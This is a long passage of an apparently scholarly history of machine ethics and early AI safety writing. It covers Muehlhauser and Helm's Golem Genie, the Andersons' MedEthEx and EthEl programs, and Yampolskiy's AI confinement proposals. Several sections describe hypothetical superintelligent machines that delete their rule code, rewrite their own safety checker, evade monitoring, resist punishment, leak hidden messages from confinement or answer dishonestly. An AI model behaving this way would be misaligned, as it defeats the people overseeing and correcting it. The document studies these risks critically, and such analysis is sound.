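In their handbook chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky came closer to an argument about rules. The makers of a toaster imagine bread going into it and design for that, so the toaster may set fire to cloth. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not work this way because chess has too many positions to prepare a move for each. They gave up predicting its individual moves and relied on a way of choosing them that tended to lead to winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought a general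 AI would be similar. There may be no short description of all the particular things it ought to do, so its makers have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, and the machine has to be able to foresee them.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that engineers must treat ethical thinking itself as part of their subject matter. Most machine ethicists would have agreed, and the Andersons had argued for explicit ethical agents for much the same reasons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky even used the term "machine ethics" for problems such as a robot arm that might crush people.

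### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm put the whole critique together in 2012. They imagined an unstoppable genie that appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, and it will enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They named it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told, and gave it two properties:

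- **Superpower.** It can reshape the world by methods that nobody expects.
- **Literalness.** It acts only on precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

They then replaced the genie with a "machine superoptimizer", their term for a superintelligence. They preferred this term because "intelligent" suggests qualities such as honesty and modesty, which a machine could lack and still be extremely good at reaching its goals.

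A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience. If its makers defined pleasure by what happens in human brains, it could operate on people until they found it blissful to lie still on the ground. A machine told to minimise human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly. If a machine were told to satisfy people's desires, rewiring those desires could be easier than satisfying them, because they are inconsistent and conflict with one another.

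The argument depends heavily on literalness, which Muehlhauser and Helm stipulated. One could object that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would know that nobody wanted this, and Yudkowsky's comment of 2001 points in that direction. The usual reply is that knowing what people meant doesn't give a machine any reason to do it if its goal is something else. That reply is sound, but the builder must then make the machine care about what people meant, and a better list of principles may not help with that at all.

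Muehlhauser and Helm considered rules separately from goals. A machine will treat rules outside its goals as obstacles, and it could delete the code that contains them or build new machines without them. If designers make a rule one of the machine's goals, they have to define the rule's terms, and "do not harm humans" requires exact definitions of "harm" and "humans".

They also had evidence from psychology that people don't know their own values well. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the wrong photograph. Most of the men didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. In another, surgery had separated the two halves of a patient's brain, and researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half. He got up, and then explained that he had done so because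 he wanted a drink.

These experiments support the claim that people can't simply report what they value. They are weaker evidence that nobody could ever state it, since a man who is wrong about why he likes a face may be right that he doesn't want to lie on the ground for ever. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that people's values would turn out simpler after reflection. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, an essay on the ethics website Reducing Suffering, draws a different conclusion from the difficulty. It argues that most ethical theories are probably very hard to formalise, and that this favours preference utilitarianism, which tells people to satisfy preferences and may be easier to formalise. Muehlhauser and Helm would worry about what a superoptimizer did with those preferences.

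### Whom Muehlhauser and Helm named

Muehlhauser and Helm, unlike Yudkowsky, named machine ethicists, though they didn't always describe them accurately. They cited two people for rule-following machines, Powers and the economist Robin Hanson. Powers had spoken at Arlington on duty-based ethics and proposed a machine that would apply Kant's test, roughly that you should act only on a rule you could want everyone to follow. Hanson, cited for his 2009 blog post "Prefer Law to Values", belonged to the circle around *Overcoming Bias*, not to machine ethics.

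They cited four more papers, including McLaren's, Guarini's, and Rzepka and Araki's, as work on machines that learn general ethical principles from particular cases. That description doesn't quite fit any of these three. McLaren's programs found old cases and principles relevant to a new problem and left the judgement to a person. Guarini's neural network sorted cases without stating a principle, although he came to think that revising one's moral views required principles. Rzepka and Araki wanted a household robot to follow majority opinion, as measured by word counts on the web.

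The description does fit the Andersons' work, which Muehlhauser and Helm placed elsewhere. They admitted that they could not show that every moral theory would fail in a superoptimizer, and listed many that they had no space to test. One was the British philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties, for which they cited the Andersons and Armen. The cited paper describes a program that learns a general principle from cases. So the best-known working system in machine ethics appears in the critique as an untested theory, and readers who didn't look up the paper wouldn't learn what the system did.

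They also cited machine ethicists in support of their argument. They quoted the Andersons on the need to avoid vagueness in programming a machine, and Moor's remark that more powerful machines will need a more powerful machine ethics. Like Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello, they concluded that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the field had never thought about the problem.

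### The assumptions that fail

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton made the more careful version of the critique three years earlier, in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), without accusing anyone of naivety. They wrote that machine ethicists usually had in mind machines somewhere between those of the day and human beings, designed step by step and surrounded by people. They thought this picture was realistic for the near future and made the problem much easier. They also noted, citing Anderson and Anderson, that machine ethicists themselves widely regarded Asimov's laws as insufficient.

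Shulman and his colleagues begin their explanation of what goes wrong with the computer scientist Gary Drescher's distinction between two kinds of machine. A situation-action machine has rules that pair a stimulus with a response. A choice machine assigns values to outcomes and picks the action it expects to do best by those values. A thermostat is a simple example of the first kind. Its rules serve its designer's purpose only because of how the house works, and it keeps following them if the house changes. Shulman and his colleagues thought that a lot of work in machine ethics relied on the surroundings in a similar way, through four assumptions that would probably fail for a superintelligence.

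| Assumption | Whom they cited for it | What a superintelligence would need |
|---|---|---|
| People design the machine, and it can't change its own design | Veruggio, on the EURON roadmap | Goals that it doesn't want to rewrite |
| People are stronger than the machine, so they can give it reasons to cooperate | Nobody | A preference for the outcomes humanity prefers, for their own sake |
| Designers can test it in conditions much like those it will work in | Wallach, Allen and Smit | Motives that stay harmless as its knowledge, abilities and incentives change |
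| Designers can improve it gradually under close supervision | Wallach, Allen and Smit | The right goals before any sudden jump in intelligence |

Everyone who builds a household robot makes these assumptions, usually with good reason. The argument is that they stop being reasonable once machines reach some level of ability, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. Shulman and his colleagues therefore thought research should start early, even if superintelligence is unlikely, because so much would depend on it. They asked machine ethicists to take up the subject.

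The histories that make this charge were imprecise about what machine ethics was. They treated "roboethics" as another name for it, and so used Veruggio, who wrote about the conduct of people, to represent an assumption about machines. They also sorted machines into implicit and full ethical agents, leaving out Moor's explicit agents, which most machine ethicists were trying to build. This makes the field look more dependent on unstated goals than it was.

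Their complaint is also nearly the reverse of the charge of rule-writing. They objected that machine ethicists leave too much unstated, because a robot's circumstances supply the rest. As a remedy, they proposed a choice machine whose values fully reflect humanity's, and they admitted that this is hard, partly because people can't see the causes of their own moral intuitions.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton took up the difficulty of choosing those values in a companion paper at the same Tokyo conference, *Which consequentialism?* (2009). Some machine ethicists had suggested consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Shulman and his colleagues pointed out that consequentialism is a large family of theories with many "free variables" about which intuitions conflict. LessWrong's wiki entry on the paper, *Moral divergence*, describes these variables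 as the dimensions along which consequentialist theories differ. Muehlhauser and Helm cited the paper when they raised two such difficulties, comparing one person's gain with another's and adding up value across people.

Shulman and his colleagues also compared a human-level machine that carries out a theory with a person who believes in it. The difference is presumably that a utilitarian philosopher has other motives and will balk at a monstrous conclusion, while a machine built only to carry out the theory will not. They concluded that machine ethics needs moral psychology, the study of how people actually make moral judgements, to succeed fully. Their criticism again came from close to the field. Wallach, Allen and Smit had already called the variety of these theories a serious challenge, and the 2009 paper develops their point.

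### Extrapolated volition as machine ethics

One of the three went further and presented the Friendly AI proposal as a contribution to the field. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, Tarleton (2010) took machine ethics to be the search for ways to make future intelligent machines act to people's benefit. He thought this becomes especially difficult and important once the machines are at least as intelligent as people. He recommended Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition instead of programming in any particular moral theory.

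Tarleton compared this with other proposals for artificial moral agents, citing "Wallach & Collin 2007", apparently meaning Wallach and Colin Allen. The mistake suggests he may not have known their work well, but he did treat the two groups as working on the same problem.

If coherent extrapolated volition is machine ethics, the critique also applies to it. The programmers have to state the procedure for finding the values, though not the values themselves, and a powerful optimiser could exploit a mistake in the procedure just as it could exploit a mistake in a rule. Muehlhauser and Helm, who also favoured extrapolation, listed many unanswered questions about it, including which method to use, whose values to extrapolate, and whether a machine could run the process without doing unacceptable harm.

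Yudkowsky (2004) openly presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as provisional, joking that it would not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. Later advice was more cautious. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that carried much of his later writing on alignment, the proposal is too complicated for the first advanced AI, which should probably do limited tasks. The Andersons had also wanted to begin with something limited, though for different reasons and with far weaker machines.

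### What the Andersons' programs did

The Andersons built working programs, so it is possible to check what they relied on. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two. The older one, Jeremy, applied a single principle, that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. For each possible action, the user named the people affected and estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each of them, and how likely. Jeremy turned the pleasure estimate into a number from 2 to −2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied them, and added up the products for everyone affected.

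The theory doesn't supply those numbers. Suppose one action is somewhat likely to please somebody very much, and another is very likely to please them somewhat. The first scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so Jeremy recommends the first. If the programmers had set "somewhat likely" at 0.35, the first would score 0.7 and Jeremy would recommend the second.

Jeremy is also a very small choice machine of the kind Shulman and his colleagues asked for, but it has the wrong values, as the Andersons knew. They wrote that most ethicists think Jeremy's theory could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They rejected every theory based on a single absolute principle, including Kant's, because such theories miss how complex moral decisions are. Six years later, Muehlhauser and Helm raised much the same objection on the scale of the universe, using the example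 of a pleasure-maximising machine.

The Andersons turned to Ross, who had listed seven duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and not doing harm. Each is *prima facie*, meaning that a person should fulfil it unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger when they conflict. The Andersons hoped that a program could learn such a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

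MedEthEx, their medical adviser, dealt with one dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient refuses it. Should the worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? Three duties apply: to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy, meaning the patient's right to decide. A person scored both options on each duty:

- For harm and for benefit, the scores run from −2, a serious violation of the duty, to +2, the fullest satisfaction of it.
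- For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if pain, false beliefs or something similar has distorted it.

Harm and loss of benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them, each described below by the right option's scores minus the wrong option's.

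| The patient refuses | Right answer | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about it | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
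| Safe surgery for a growth on his face, probably because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The Andersons and Armen added the same four cases with the options swapped, as examples of wrong answers. They used inductive logic programming, a technique in which a program looks for logical conditions that are true of all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. Write $\Delta h$, $\Delta b$ and $\Delta a$ for the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy between one option and another. MedEthEx learned that the first option is preferable if at least one of these is true:

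$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Delta a \ge 3\\
&\Delta h \ge -1 \ \text{ and }\ \Delta b \ge -3 \ \text{ and }\ \Delta a \ge -1\\
&\Delta h \ge 1 \ \text{ and }\ \Delta a \ge -2\\
&\Delta b \ge 3 \ \text{ and }\ \Delta a \ge -2
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, the worker should challenge a refusal only if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. In a new case, a frightened patient refuses a treatment that would prevent moderate harm but bring no other benefit. Trying again scores 2 points better than accepting on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy, so the third condition holds and the worker should try again.

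The Andersons reported that the principle also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. This is a real but small result. The answers counted as right came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the judgement of the team's own ethicist. The team assumed that other bioethicists would agree. The principle therefore generalised from four of these judgements to the rest, within a range of cases that the team had defined in advance.

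The conditions soon fail outside the 18 cases. If two options have identical scores, all the differences are 0, and the second condition makes each option preferable to the other. The team could fairly reply that they never meant the conditions as a finished principle. They described their reach beyond the training cases as partly speculative and expected to correct them whenever a counterexample turned up. That is a sensible way to improve an adviser, but Shulman and his colleagues argue that nobody may get the chance to correct a superintelligence this way.

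The Andersons then gave the same principle to EthEl, a reminder system for elderly patients. A doctor enters estimates of how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and does the same for the lost benefit. The scores change over time, until reminding the patient becomes preferable to leaving them alone, or telling the doctor becomes preferable to keeping quiet. Unlike MedEthEx, which only gave advice, EthEl acts on its conclusions. In the 2006 conference paper *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen had called the adviser a useful first step towards machines that deal with patients themselves.

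In both systems a person makes the hardest judgements. The programs never have to recognise harm or find out whether a patient is thinking clearly, because the user enters the answer. They still lack the definition of "harm" that Muehlhauser and Helm thought so difficult, and rely on the user's common sense instead. *Prima facie* duties may be a good way to represent moral conflict, but these programs did not show how a machine could score them by itself.

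Others in machine ethics noticed this kind of gap. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a paper from Tufts University, found that even a very simple ethical rule in a seemingly trivial setting demands surprisingly complex abilities of a robot. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* (2018), Arvan argued that existing approaches make machines read moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably, and used GenEth, a later program of the Andersons, as an illustration. Progress in medicine was slow. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* claimed the first algorithm to advise on a range of medical dilemmas. This later clinical adviser was also trained on cases, and the paper reported that it was hard to make the duties measurable.

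### Wallach and Allen on rules

Muehlhauser and Helm's best example of a rule that defeats itself comes from *Moral Machines*. A machine whose only rule is never to harm people faces a situation in which everything it could do, including nothing, harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm credited Wallach and Allen for the example, and also organised their critique using the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up".

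Wallach and Allen were therefore critics of rule-writing before the Friendly AI group began to cite them. Wallach's doubts about Asimov's laws and the utilitarian calculation, and Allen's about conflicts between principles, led them to favour a hybrid of stated principles and learning.

Muehlhauser and Helm discussed top-down and bottom-up methods but not the hybrid. Their arguments would also apply to it, because the learned part could still learn the wrong thing from its examples. They illustrated this problem with an old story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A stated principle might catch some errors like this, but probably not those its writers hadn't thought of.

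### Which authors the critique fits

The premise that machine ethicists govern behaviour by stated principles is true of Powers's Kantian machine, of Jeremy, and of Della Foresta (2020), who argued that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine ethic and rejected two bottom-up alternatives. That paper came years after the critique, so the critique did not attack a straw man, even if the leading figures of the 2000s had moved away from the approach. The premise is partly true of MedEthEx, whose makers stated the duties and let the program learn how to balance them, and of Wallach and Allen's hybrid. It is false of Guarini's network, of McLaren's programs, which made no decisions, and of Rzepka and Araki's opinion counts.

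Machine ethicists mostly accepted that human values are too complex to state, and the Andersons abandoned single principles for this reason. The disagreement was about what to do next. The Andersons worked on one small area at a time, while Muehlhauser, Helm and Tarleton looked for a procedure that could find all human values at once, since a superintelligence would not stay inside a small area.

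The charge of naivety has most force where it rests on the premise about optimisers. In 2007 the Andersons replied to the fear that a machine might start out ethical and later turn to serving its own interests. They said this fear probably comes from experience of human beings, who may have evolved to be selfish, and that people could build machines without that flaw. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his 2001 text, in a section headed "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". But a machine doesn't have to be selfish to remove whatever stands between it and its goal. Muehlhauser and Helm relied on Omohundro for this argument, and the Andersons' reply doesn't address it.

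The Andersons also claimed more for their field than it could deliver. In the same year they offered machine ethics as a "more realistic solution" than Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. Joy had feared human extinction, but their evidence was a program for a single medical dilemma. The conclusion that machine ethics fails when it matters most is a fair response to this claim. It is much less fair to Wallach and Allen, who said they were writing about machines of the near future, or to anyone who offered only a method for care robots. Only Shulman and his colleagues' version holds against the field generally, because it is limited to cases where the methods' assumptions stop being true. Yampolskiy's objection was different, since he doubted that anyone should be trying to build moral machines at all.

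## Safety engineering proposed as a replacement for machine ethics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who specialised in biometrics and digital forensics, thought that machine ethicists had the wrong goal. He proposed a new field, which he named "AI safety engineering", at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. The printed version is *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (Yampolskiy 2013).

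Roman Yampolskiy complained that most papers in machine ethics were purely philosophical and consisted mostly of arguments over whose morality to install in machines, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics. Since people don't share one set of norms, he wrote, no code could satisfy all of humanity.

His main objection would stand even if the literature were excellent. A machine that passed the Moral Turing Test would only match human performance, and people do immoral things. He wanted machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", not Moor's full ethical agents debating right and wrong. In his view, a machine should never be in a position to end a human life or make any other non-trivial moral judgement about people. People could not take such power back once they had handed it over.

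To show how this might happen, Yampolskiy quoted the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The danger is real, but it has little to do with machine ethics. People could become as dependent on a program that runs a power grid and contains no moral principles. Kaczynski's scenario is a reason to limit what people delegate to machines, but it doesn't settle whether the machines they do rely on should have some ethics.

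Yampolskiy gave another reason in an interview with Muehlhauser, published on MIRI's website in 2013. He said people have no way to reward or punish a machine for its decisions, so a machine with moral authority would be "an immortal dictator with perfect immunity against any prosecution". People can't punish an autopilot either, but they can hold its makers responsible. The argument works best against those who would hold the machine responsible instead of its makers.

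It also fits badly with the conference paper, where Yampolskiy quoted Hanson's "Prefer Law to Values" at length and with approval. Hanson thought that people needn't care much what robots want as long as the robots obey a shared law, even when they are vastly more capable than people. But laws usually depend on punishment. Hanson's answer was that robots might keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves, though nobody could force them to.

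### What safety engineers would do

Yampolskiy proposed that scientific work on safe machines should "supplement" the philosophy, although his subtitle suggests a replacement. He also wanted safety engineers to know the latest work in machine ethics. Much of the work he proposed was computer security. He defined the AI confinement problem as how to keep an AI in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, openly or through hidden channels, without permission.

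People could still put "safe questions" to a confined machine. In Yampolskiy's example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, knows that one will work, and needs three years to develop and test each. Yampolskiy thought it safe to ask the machine which to try first, because both answers are equally likely to be right, a person could find the answer unaided, and a one-bit answer leaves hardly any room for a hidden message.

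He added that asking could only speed up the work, which isn't quite true. A scientist who guesses will finish after three years or six, 4.5 on average. An honest machine brings this down to three, and a machine that always lies raises it to six. The method limits the harm a hostile machine can do, but wrong answers can still slow the work.

Yampolskiy's grand challenge for the field was to make a self-improving machine safe. Its safety mechanism would have to work after thousands of generations of redesign without human help, and ideally each generation would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check. He acknowledged that a single bug, even one introduced later by a hardware fault, would void the guarantee.

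He also argued that research on artificial general intelligence was unethical, partly because such a machine might be conscious and suffer. He wanted review boards like those in medicine to decide which projects to restrict or ban. A page later he rejected rights for robots because, he said, machines can't feel pain, or at least designers can make them unable to.

### Diana Gordon's adaptive agents

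Yampolskiy wrote that some concrete work on AI safety had already begun, citing three papers by Diana Gordon (later Gordon-Spears), a computer scientist who had worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The earliest was "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers", from 1998. Gordon explained her method more fully in "Asimovian Adaptive Agents", which ML Anthology dates to 2000.

Gordon started from the problem that designers can't foresee everything an agent will meet, so the agent has to learn, but learning makes it harder to predict. Each of her agents' plans is a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In her example of a planetary mission, one rover is either collecting samples or delivering them, and a second is either receiving or delivering. The lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving. The three have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible joint states.

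Before the mission, a program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach and tests whether a required property always holds. For a software agent, the property might be "never delete a user's file". In symbols, the program asks whether

$$S \models P,$$

meaning that plan $S$ satisfies property $P$. If it doesn't, the program produces a counterexample, which can guide a repair.

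Gordon's agents change their plans as they learn in the field, so the plans need retesting. The test has to be fast, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten states each have $10^{10}$ joint states. Gordon proved that certain kinds of change can never break certain classes of property, so an agent can make those changes without a new test. For other changes, she wrote algorithms that retest only the affected part of the plan. In her experiments, one of these algorithms ran up to half a billion times faster than a full test.

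Yampolskiy's grand challenge is a much harder version of Gordon's problem. Gordon's agents make small changes to a simple plan, people choose which properties to check, and the agents don't change the checker. A self-improving machine might rewrite the checker too.

Gordon's work also makes it harder to separate safety engineering from machine ethics. She offered it as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's paper on Asimov's First Law, and treated that law as a property to break down into testable ones. The logicians at Arlington wanted proofs that an action was permissible, while Gordon wanted proofs that an agent would stay within bounds set by its users. If the bound is "do not harm a human", both approaches require someone to define harm.

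### The paper with Joshua Fox

Yampolskiy then expanded the conference paper into a journal article with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. They kept the general plan and many of the sentences, but dropped the subtitle about the "wrong approach" and changed several positions.

| Subject | Yampolskiy alone | Yampolskiy and Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's law-abiding robots | Quoted with approval | Perhaps enough for machines near human level, but not for a superintelligence, which could evade monitoring and resist punishment |
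| Safety of a self-improving machine | A safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations | No rule or constraint will do, because the machine "must want to cooperate" |
| Moral judgements about people | Never, unless trivial | Never, unless trivial or people are confident that the judgements are what they "truly consider ethical" |
| Main danger | Machines come to dominate people | Extinction, not domination |
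| Rights for robots | A "definite 'no'" | No, unless the robots have the qualities that give people moral status |

The most important change was to the rule about moral judgements. Yampolskiy had ruled them out, but he and Fox now allowed them on a condition. Their new proposal also required such judgements, because they wanted machines with human-friendly values that the machines would provably keep while improving themselves. A machine with those values and enough power to shape the world would constantly have to judge what is good for people.

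Yampolskiy and Fox could reply that their machine would still be a tool. They objected to machines "deliberating about what is right and coming to uncertain solutions", and their own machine would have stable goals that people had verified. But they also described human values as a complex and inconsistent mixture, and warned against optimising any one of them alone. Nobody can work out in advance how such a mixture applies to every case, so the machine would have to do some of the deliberating. They therefore accepted much of what Yampolskiy had rejected, including giving machines power that people can't take back. He had refused to hand over power because the decision was irreversible, whereas he and Fox concluded that people should be certain before making it.

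Yampolskiy and Fox's account of the field is also odd. They list Friendly AI as a variant of machine ethics, alongside the Andersons' work and roboethics, and say that the growth of research on the ethics and safety of machines has brought no real progress. Yet they later say that machines without "Friendliness" will destroy humanity, so in effect they chose one of the variants on their list and asked for proofs.

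Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that the proofs would be hard. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A machine deciding whether to approve a successor that reasons by the same rules may run into this limit, because trusting the successor's proofs would mean trusting its own. But they saw one advantage in that the machine would help preserve its own goals. They borrowed the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die.

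*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's work, uses the same example but also points out a drawback of keeping values fixed. An AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper suggests a remedy close to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Yampolskiy and Fox don't discuss moral progress, though a proof that a machine keeps its values would also guarantee that it keeps its makers' moral mistakes.

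### The exchange with Muehlhauser

In the 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy said that machine ethicists want to build an artificial ethicist, while a safety engineer treats an AI as a product and asks only whether it strictly follows its formal specification. He compared a drone that decides for itself whom to shoot with one that finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide. He admitted that real cases are less clear-cut. A drone that picks out possible targets has already made part of the judgement, and a tired operator may approve whatever it suggests.

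Muehlhauser saw safety engineering and machine ethics as complementary. He thought safety engineering might be enough for the limited systems of the day, but that constraints would not hold a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence, so people would have to make sure its goals matched their own. He asked whether Yampolskiy thought safety engineering would be enough for such machines too, or thought the world could be persuaded never to build them.

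Yampolskiy accepted that safety engineering works only on machines that are not fully autonomous, but he thought it was the best anyone could do because fully autonomous machines "can never be safe". He argued that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can program them, and that any attempt to correct this would turn humanity into something else. Even if the values were fixed, nobody could know that a self-modifying machine smarter than people would keep to them. He expected limits on verification to rule out the proof that he and Fox had asked for.

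Yampolskiy predicted that a very intelligent machine would treat its concern for people as a bias and get rid of it, as intelligent people learn to do with constraints society has taught them. Muehlhauser replied that what counts as rational depends on an agent's goals, so a machine that valued human flourishing for its own sake would have no reason to regard that as a mistake. Yampolskiy's counterexample was people raised from childhood to serve God who give up that goal as adults. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, said this had happened to him, but thought human minds are too disorderly to tell us much about a machine designed as a rational agent.

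Muehlhauser could have given a stronger reply by arguing that someone who stops believing in God has changed their mind about a fact, which leaves their wish to serve God without an object. A machine that valued human flourishing would lose its goal this way only if it stopped believing that people exist. But Muehlhauser conceded that even rational agents sometimes change their basic goals, and this was enough for Yampolskiy, whose argument required only that a friendly machine might become unfriendly.

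By this point Muehlhauser and Yampolskiy disagreed mostly about how safe the machine had to be. Muehlhauser asked whether people could make the risk small enough to be worth running it, especially if somebody else was about to run a less safe one. Yampolskiy wanted a permanent, completely safe option and said he saw none. He thought confinement and safety engineering would at best delay the problems. He didn't think restricting everyone's technology to the level of the Amish was practical or desirable, and he would not have been surprised if the first AI was built in somebody's garage.

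Yampolskiy's demand for certainty is stricter than the standard engineers use. A later post on safety engineering, MIRI (2014), quoted specialists in unmanned systems who thought full testing was becoming impossible. They saw safety as risk analysis, in which a system appears safe after a given amount of testing. Muehlhauser's question about acceptable risk was closer to their view.

Yampolskiy remains pessimistic. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), he says he doesn't think people can control a superintelligence indefinitely. He is also calling for a pause in developing superintelligent general AI until developers can assure its safety, if they ever can.

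### Too much authority or too crude a morality

Yampolskiy originally objected that machine ethicists would give machines too much moral authority. The Friendly AI group of Muehlhauser, Helm and Tarleton had nearly the opposite complaint, that machine ethicists would give machines too crude a morality, because human values are too complex to state as a few principles. Building a machine with a fuller grasp of human values would answer their complaint but make Yampolskiy's worry worse, because people would be more tempted to let it decide.

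The Andersons' programs show how Yampolskiy's rule differs from Muehlhauser and Helm's argument. Yampolskiy's rule would allow MedEthEx, which only advised a health worker. It would forbid EthEl, which made a small moral judgement about a person when it decided for itself when to disturb a patient. Muehlhauser and Helm's argument gives hardly any reason to worry about EthEl, which is far too weak to exploit a gap in its principles. But their preferred solution, in which a superintelligence works out what people would ideally want and acts on it, would give a machine more authority than anything the Andersons built.

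This also means that an opponent of machine ethics can't simply combine the two criticisms. Yampolskiy's paper with Fox tries to do so and ends up much closer to Friendly AI than to his original position.

Yampolskiy and the Andersons disagreed less about limited machines, the kind most machine ethicists were working on, than his subtitle suggests. The Andersons also wanted to keep machines out of morally disputed areas, and McLaren didn't want machines making ethical decisions at all. Yampolskiy and the Andersons mainly disagreed about situations that no designer foresaw. The Andersons wanted a care robot to judge these for itself. Yampolskiy would have it follow its specification and leave moral questions to people, but he doesn't say what it should do when the specification doesn't cover a situation and nobody is there to ask.

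### Who coined "AI safety"

The University of Louisville says that Yampolskiy "literally coined the term 'AI safety'". The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* also credits him and names the 2011 paper as the source.

He claimed less in the paper. He introduced "AI Safety Engineering" as his term for a new field, which is good evidence that he named it. A few lines later he used "AI safety research" without explanation, as though readers would know the term. He also cited the Singularity Institute's 2010 introduction. The surviving copy contains the phrase "AI safety technologies", but the institute edited that copy after becoming MIRI in 2013, so the phrase may not have been in the version he read.

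Similar wording had already appeared in May 2003, when Hibbard complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the institute had overlooked the importance of politics in "creating safe AI". That phrase is very close to "AI safety", which joins two ordinary words that several people could have put together independently.

The article *AI safety* on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia, more carefully credits Yampolskiy only with the term "AI safety engineering". It also says that he listed earlier failures of AI systems when he introduced the term, but the printed paper has no such list. The Lifeboat Foundation relies on the same paper, so its larger claim probably comes from dropping the word "engineering".

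## Roboethics and the ethics of the people who build robots

Yampolskiy wanted people to keep moral decisions for themselves. The European roboticists who founded roboethics had also begun with people, seven years before his Thessaloniki paper, but they asked how the designers, makers and users of robots should behave. Their main product was a 2006 roadmap. Muehlhauser, Rice and Naik, and Burden and colleagues all leave it out of their histories of AI safety, so the labels "naive rule-writing", "parallel effort" and "forerunner" have to be checked against the roadmap itself.

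### From Sanremo to Genoa

Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and officially introduced it in early 2004 at the Sanremo symposium, a two-day meeting of roboticists and humanities scholars. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010), an interview on the Austrian defence ministry's website, he recalled that before then no encyclopaedia had the word and a Google search found nothing for it. He liked that it sounded like "bioethics".

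Veruggio compared robotics with nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science, where researchers had faced the ethics of their work only when shocking events or public alarm forced them to. Robotics had not yet had a dramatic case of its own, and he and his colleagues wanted to hold the discussion before it did.

In 2005 EURON, the European robotics network, agreed to fund a project on roboethics, which Veruggio's School of Robotics in Genoa coordinated. The organisers invited people who had already worked on the ethics of technology and asked each for a paper on their own speciality, plus shorter ones on anything else they wanted to discuss. The group met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The project produced the 42-page *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), which drew on contributions from more than fifty scientists and technologists.

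They wrote that it could not be a declaration of principles, because a workshop had no authority to issue one, and that it was not a list of answers. When the South Korean government was drawing up an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio commented in *Model behaviour*, a piece for the magazine *The Engineer*, that a charter ought to contain answers, while roboethics was still "identifying the real questions".

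### People first, robots later

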